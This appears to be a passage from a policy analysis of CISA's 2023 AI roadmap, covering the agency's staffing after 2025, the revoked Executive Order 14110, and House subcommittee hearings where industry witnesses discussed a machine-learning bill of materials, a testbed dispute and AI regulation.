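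At the time, CISA did not plan to restore its earlier staffing. In *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, written testimony for the hearing, Gottumukkala (2026) said the agency needed the right workforce, "not a larger one". By late June the department had changed its position. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA was "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 jobs, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). That would replace roughly 60% of the departures shown in the chart. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances.

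Nick Andersen, then acting director, named the cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions among the hiring priorities, along with regional field staff. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that Andersen also wanted general infrastructure experts who could "pivot from day to day" in place of advisers who each know one sector. Generalists may suit an agency short of people, but they are less suited to assessing AI sector by sector, which requires knowing how a dam or a hospital works.

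### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. By then CISA had finished its one-off tasks under the order; according to CISA, the pilot was the last of them. The revocation mattered more for recurring work, especially the yearly sector risk assessments, because the second round was due that month. There is no known public record of whether the agencies submitted it. Trump also ended the process that might have made the infrastructure safety guidelines mandatory.

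The roadmap was CISA's own plan, so it did not automatically end with the order, but its term had already run out at the end of 2024. In September 2025, CISA's AI web page still presented it as a plan the agency "will implement". CISA has since marked the document as archived. This label means the document is no longer current, but does not indicate how much of the plan CISA completed. The agency has published no known closing report.

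The roadmap has no known successor devoted to AI. On October 26, 2026, CISA published "CISA 2030", a strategy for the whole agency with three pillars, "defend, harden, prevail" (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). It improves on the roadmap in one respect, by including a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

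CISA's newer AI duties come from the White House. Trump created Gold Eagle through Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. In June 2026, CISA was using "ruthless" prioritization to handle a wave of new AI mandates with a depleted workforce, according to *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (PYMNTS, 2026). That month, an official previewed a directive under which federal agencies would plan first for the most devastating attacks, according to *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The preview concerned cyber risk in general and is not evidence that CISA carried out any of the roadmap's AI objectives.

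CISA's place in federal AI policy has also become less certain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House set up a task force in 2026 to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks but left CISA out of its public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators.

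## What committee members asked, and whom they asked

CISA officials testified before the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in April and October 2023, before the roadmap came out. When the subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's role in AI that December, four weeks after the release, all four witnesses came from industry. Members asked good questions about CISA's AI work, but they asked most of them of people outside the agency. The committee is not known to have held a hearing where it questioned CISA's leaders mainly about the roadmap.

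### Before the roadmap, with CISA in the room

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, was the only witness at the April 27, 2023, hearing. In the transcript, *CISA 2025* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2023), neither her opening remarks nor her written testimony mentions AI. The subject came up in the second round of questions, when Mike Ezell, a Mississippi Republican, asked what cybersecurity threat Congress should be watching most closely. She named both China and AI.

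Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, argued that the United States couldn't slow down on AI because its adversaries wouldn't, and asked whether anyone was building defensive AI to counter hostile AI. Easterly said she was no technical expert but knew of work on both attack and defense. She worried that companies were building AI to maximize profits, whereas governments had built nuclear weapons and had reasons not to use them.

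Eric Swalwell of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether AI would make "zero-click" attacks cheaper. These attacks break into a device without the victim clicking anything, and at the time they were expensive to mount. Easterly replied, "I don't have a technical study on that, but I would assume so."

These exchanges were about AI's dangers in general rather than CISA's plans. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chaired the subcommittee, came closer to those plans in a written question after the hearing. He asked whether civilian agencies were making adequate use of AI-enabled tools to defend their networks, and if not, why not. CISA had not answered that or any other written question from the hearing when the committee published the transcript.

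In another exchange that day, which was not about AI, Swalwell asked how CISA set its priorities. Easterly said that every division had an annual operating plan with its own measures of effectiveness and performance, which she tracked each quarter. CISA later left the roadmap's more specific measures to its annual operating plans, so the subcommittee already knew where to look for them.

Garbarino also passed on a complaint from companies in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the program to which CISA later added JCDC.AI. The companies liked the idea of the collaborative but said the information they received was often late or already public. Easterly said she had heard both praise and criticism, and offered to provide a fuller account of recent feedback later.

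Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, testified about the security of federal networks on October 25, five days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Swalwell said in his opening statement that AI would change what attackers could do and how well agencies could defend themselves. Goldstein did not mention AI in his spoken or written statement, both printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance* (2024).

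His written statement is still useful for judging the roadmap because it shows how CISA reported on long-running work. He wrote that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, and had cut the share left exposed for 45 days or more by 72%. The roadmap, published less than three weeks later, gave no baseline or target for any of its AI measures.

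The parties disagreed more about CISA's budget than about AI. Swalwell said at the October hearing that half of the House Republicans had voted in September to cut the agency's budget by 25%. Garbarino, who supports the agency, replied that he thought a majority had voted to support it.

### December 2023: four witnesses from industry

The subcommittee held a hearing on AI on December 12, with no one from CISA on the panel. Garbarino said he wanted the witnesses to help members develop "productive questions for DHS and CISA", according to the transcript, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2024).

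Garbarino and Swalwell broadly agreed about the roadmap. Garbarino said that AI was fundamentally software, and that CISA should build it into existing programs instead of creating new ones. He praised the agency for releasing the roadmap and the joint guidelines promptly, but said the executive order's effectiveness would depend on its implementation. He also wanted the work to continue after the order's deadlines passed.

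Swalwell was pleased that CISA had built on existing work. He was interested in whether AI could help the agency analyze the large amounts of data it would soon receive from mandatory incident reports and network monitoring. He said CISA would need money and staff for this, and he urged colleagues to reject cuts to its budget.

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the full committee's senior Democrat, stressed civil rights in a written statement. AI systems can take on the biases of the people who build them, and he wanted developers to deal with this from the start. He also called for congressional oversight of the order because "good intentions are not enough".

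The witnesses were:

- **Ian Swanson**, chief executive of Protect AI, which sells security products for AI systems
- **Debbie Taylor Moore**, a vice president in IBM's consulting business
- **Timothy O'Neill**, chief information security officer of Hitachi Vantara, a subsidiary of the Japanese industrial group Hitachi
- **Alex Stamos**, chief trust officer of the security company SentinelOne and formerly Facebook's security chief

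All four witnesses were friendly to CISA. Moore mainly advised the agency to carry out the roadmap and get people to use its guidance, since publishing a tool doesn't mean anyone will adopt it. O'Neill wanted CISA to avoid duplicating other agencies' work, because duplication could leave manufacturers with several layers of requirements. Stamos thought the agency's early AI guidelines were smart, but said its priority should be a working system for reporting cyber incidents.

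### A bill of materials for machine learning

Swanson came closest to challenging the roadmap's premise. He supported CISA's secure by design principles and called the roadmap a good foundation, but said it could "go deeper" on how to apply those principles to AI. He argued that AI differs from typical software because it consists of data and a complex training process as well as code.

He therefore recommended that CISA and NIST create a standard "machine learning bill of materials". It would record the data, algorithms and training processes behind a model, which an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) does not. He compared AI to a cake from an unknown baker with unknown ingredients and asked whether anyone would eat it, and Garbarino said he probably would have.

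Swanson also asked whether any company or agency could give the committee a complete inventory of its machine learning models, and answered, "Likely not." Moore said CISA needed to know where AI was in use and in which applications. CISA could have completed the work listed under the roadmap's SBOM objective without producing such an inventory.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether it was even possible to collect that much information, and said he didn't know what it would look like. Swanson said it was possible, and that his own company and others sold software that could do it. Luttrell then asked how to share the results with "Rosie's Flower Shop in Magnolia, Texas". Swanson conceded that this was a challenge.

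As Luttrell's question showed, a bill of materials helps only a buyer who can read one, and a flower shop has no one to do that. When Swalwell took up the subject of small businesses, Stamos gave a more practical answer. He said they should move to cloud services, where one security team protects thousands of customers, and hire an outside firm to watch their networks.

Swanson had a commercial interest in the proposal, but O'Neill also saw the need. In written answers after the hearing, O'Neill said that anyone applying NIST's secure software framework to AI should track where data came from and how people had changed it, including the data used to train and test models. Tracking this would help to reveal tampering. His answer also suggests that CISA could extend the SBOM to cover AI without starting again.

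Swanson's other main proposal was to protect the open-source software that AI depends on, partly through "bug bounties", which pay researchers for finding flaws. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him to explain. He described a critical flaw that researchers had found in a model registry, a program that stores machine learning models. An attacker could have used the flaw to alter code, steal a model or reach other sensitive systems.

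The example supports Garbarino's view at least as well as Swanson's. The flaw was in ordinary software that held AI models, and it received a severity score like any other vulnerability. It would have been a poor test of how the disclosure process handles a flaw in a model's learned behavior, which is harder to handle.

Lee recalled Swanson saying that 80% of open-source software was at risk. He corrected her, saying that 80% of the components used to make AI are open source. In his written testimony, he made a different claim, that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data systems use open-source software. He attributed both claims to a report by the software company Synopsys.

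### Questions that needed an answer from CISA

Several members asked directly about tasks in the roadmap or the executive order. The witnesses could offer advice but couldn't say what CISA was doing.

| Member | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Garbarino | Does CISA have the expertise and capacity to support red teaming of generative AI? | Moore: everyone is looking for more AI expertise, and fixing the flaws is the hard part |
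| Garbarino | Should CISA assess risks by use of AI instead of by sector? | O'Neill: by use within each sector, because a system making decisions for infrastructure needs more confidence than one writing recipes |
| Garbarino | What would be the best structure for JCDC.AI? | Swanson: more sharing of attack techniques and more education; he didn't propose a structure |
| Lee | What should DHS and CISA share with companies from the AI pilot project? | Moore: organizations should share lessons more fully and learn from them together; she named no specific information |
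| Gimenez | How far has CISA got in helping operators run vital systems without automation? | Moore: hold exercises with everyone involved, and tell the public what to do when systems fail |

Garbarino was right to ask about risk assessments, because O'Neill's approach depends on deciding which uses of AI are most dangerous. A year later, GAO found that none of the 17 sector assessments had evaluated the level of risk. CISA could have told the subcommittee in December 2023 whether the template it sent to the other agencies that month included this step.

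Lee's question about the pilot was also a good one. The fact sheet CISA eventually published left out accuracy figures and other details that companies choosing such products would want. Moore had suggested in her written testimony that the subcommittee invite DHS to present the pilot's findings.

Before asking about JCDC.AI, Garbarino said the committee still hadn't had all its questions about the existing collaborative answered, nearly eight months after he had raised companies' complaints with Easterly. Swanson said his company already exchanged exploits and attack techniques with CISA, NIST and others at private meetings, where participants agree not to reveal who said what. This was evidence that some sharing worked without JCDC.AI, but Garbarino still didn't learn what the new body would add.

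Stamos said that companies that suffer a breach often stop talking to each other on their lawyers' advice, while criminals trade code freely. He wanted a system like the one NASA runs for aviation, in which people can report a near miss without being sued or losing their license. He didn't think CISA could do this for AI incidents. Thirteen months later, CISA published its playbook for voluntary sharing.

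Gimenez repeatedly raised the question of what would happen when defenses failed. He expected AI systems to attack and defend networks continuously, and thought every automated system would eventually be compromised. When Swanson responded by discussing the software supply chain, Gimenez said he was worried about the electric grid itself. O'Neill later gave the example of a health insurer where he had worked, whose staff had trained to approve every request for emergency treatment if the technology failed and sort out the paperwork afterward. Two years later, CISA and its foreign partners included manual fallback in their guidance on AI in industrial equipment.

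### The dispute over a testbed

The witnesses' clearest disagreement about the roadmap is in their written evidence. CISA's plans included a secure AI testbed, a controlled environment for trying out systems. O'Neill opposed this in his prepared statement because the executive order had given the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation the job of creating test environments. He wrote that CISA should help those agencies secure their testbeds and tell them which attacks to test for.

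Garbarino took up the point after the hearing, asking Moore in writing what CISA could offer that other departments couldn't. Moore gave three reasons for a CISA testbed: the agency helps share information among companies and governments, it can see the AI that federal departments use, and it knows how AI could endanger infrastructure.

Her second reason was weaker than it looked because she wrote only that CISA "seeks to have" a comprehensive view. The other two are good reasons for CISA to help design the tests, but O'Neill had already proposed that. To justify a separate facility, CISA would have needed to identify a test that the other agencies couldn't run.

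Garbarino also asked Swanson in writing whether CISA had the people and resources to deal with risks from small and open-source models, a question CISA was better placed to answer. Swanson had not replied by the time the committee published the transcript.

### Regulation and civil rights

Ezell wanted to keep the government out of AI as much as possible, and he worried that regulation would stifle American companies while adversaries moved ahead. He asked Moore whether DHS and CISA should have a role in regulating AI. She said they had lessons to contribute, and that any rules should focus on particular uses. However, Ezell didn't ask about the clause in Biden's order that could have made the safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory.

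Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, asked Stamos whether Congress had a role in regulating AI. He advised regulating AI's effects as close as possible to the people it harms. If an insurer discriminates against a customer, he said, the law should punish the discrimination whether or not a model made the decision. He doubted that rules for a few leading developers would be enough, since his students at Stanford were already building generative models as class projects. But he saw a case for protecting the most advanced models and for clarifying who is liable when something goes wrong.

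Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, followed up on the civil rights concern Thompson had raised. He cited a *Washington Post* report on an image generator that produced only women when asked for a person cleaning, and asked how developers could prevent such results. Moore recommended more diverse development teams and models whose purpose and data sources their makers can explain. Neither he nor Moore connected the question to the objective on bias in CISA's own use of AI.

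Garbarino called the hearing the subcommittee's longest of the year, at about two hours. Much of that time went to ransomware payments, financial regulators' disclosure rules, election disinformation and students cheating with chatbots, so the roadmap received fairly little scrutiny.

### From AI plans to CISA's capacity

The full committee held a hearing on AI in May 2024, a month after Easterly told House appropriators about CISA's meetings on AI-driven threats.

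On January 21, 2026, committee members questioned CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, about the agency's workforce and readiness. Democrats argued that CISA had lost too much capacity. The opposing argument was that it should return to its core mission. Gottumukkala wrote in his testimony that the agency needed the right workforce rather than a larger one.

Both arguments are relevant to the roadmap's promise of more AI expertise, but neither shows whether CISA kept it. The hearing took place six days before Politico reported Gottumukkala's ChatGPT uploads. The known written questions to him about the uploads came from Senator Grassley, not this committee.

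Members returned to AI at a hearing in June 2026. Five Democrats requested a GAO study in August, and a workforce bill followed in September. The next hearing is set for December 10, and the announced witnesses include no one from CISA.
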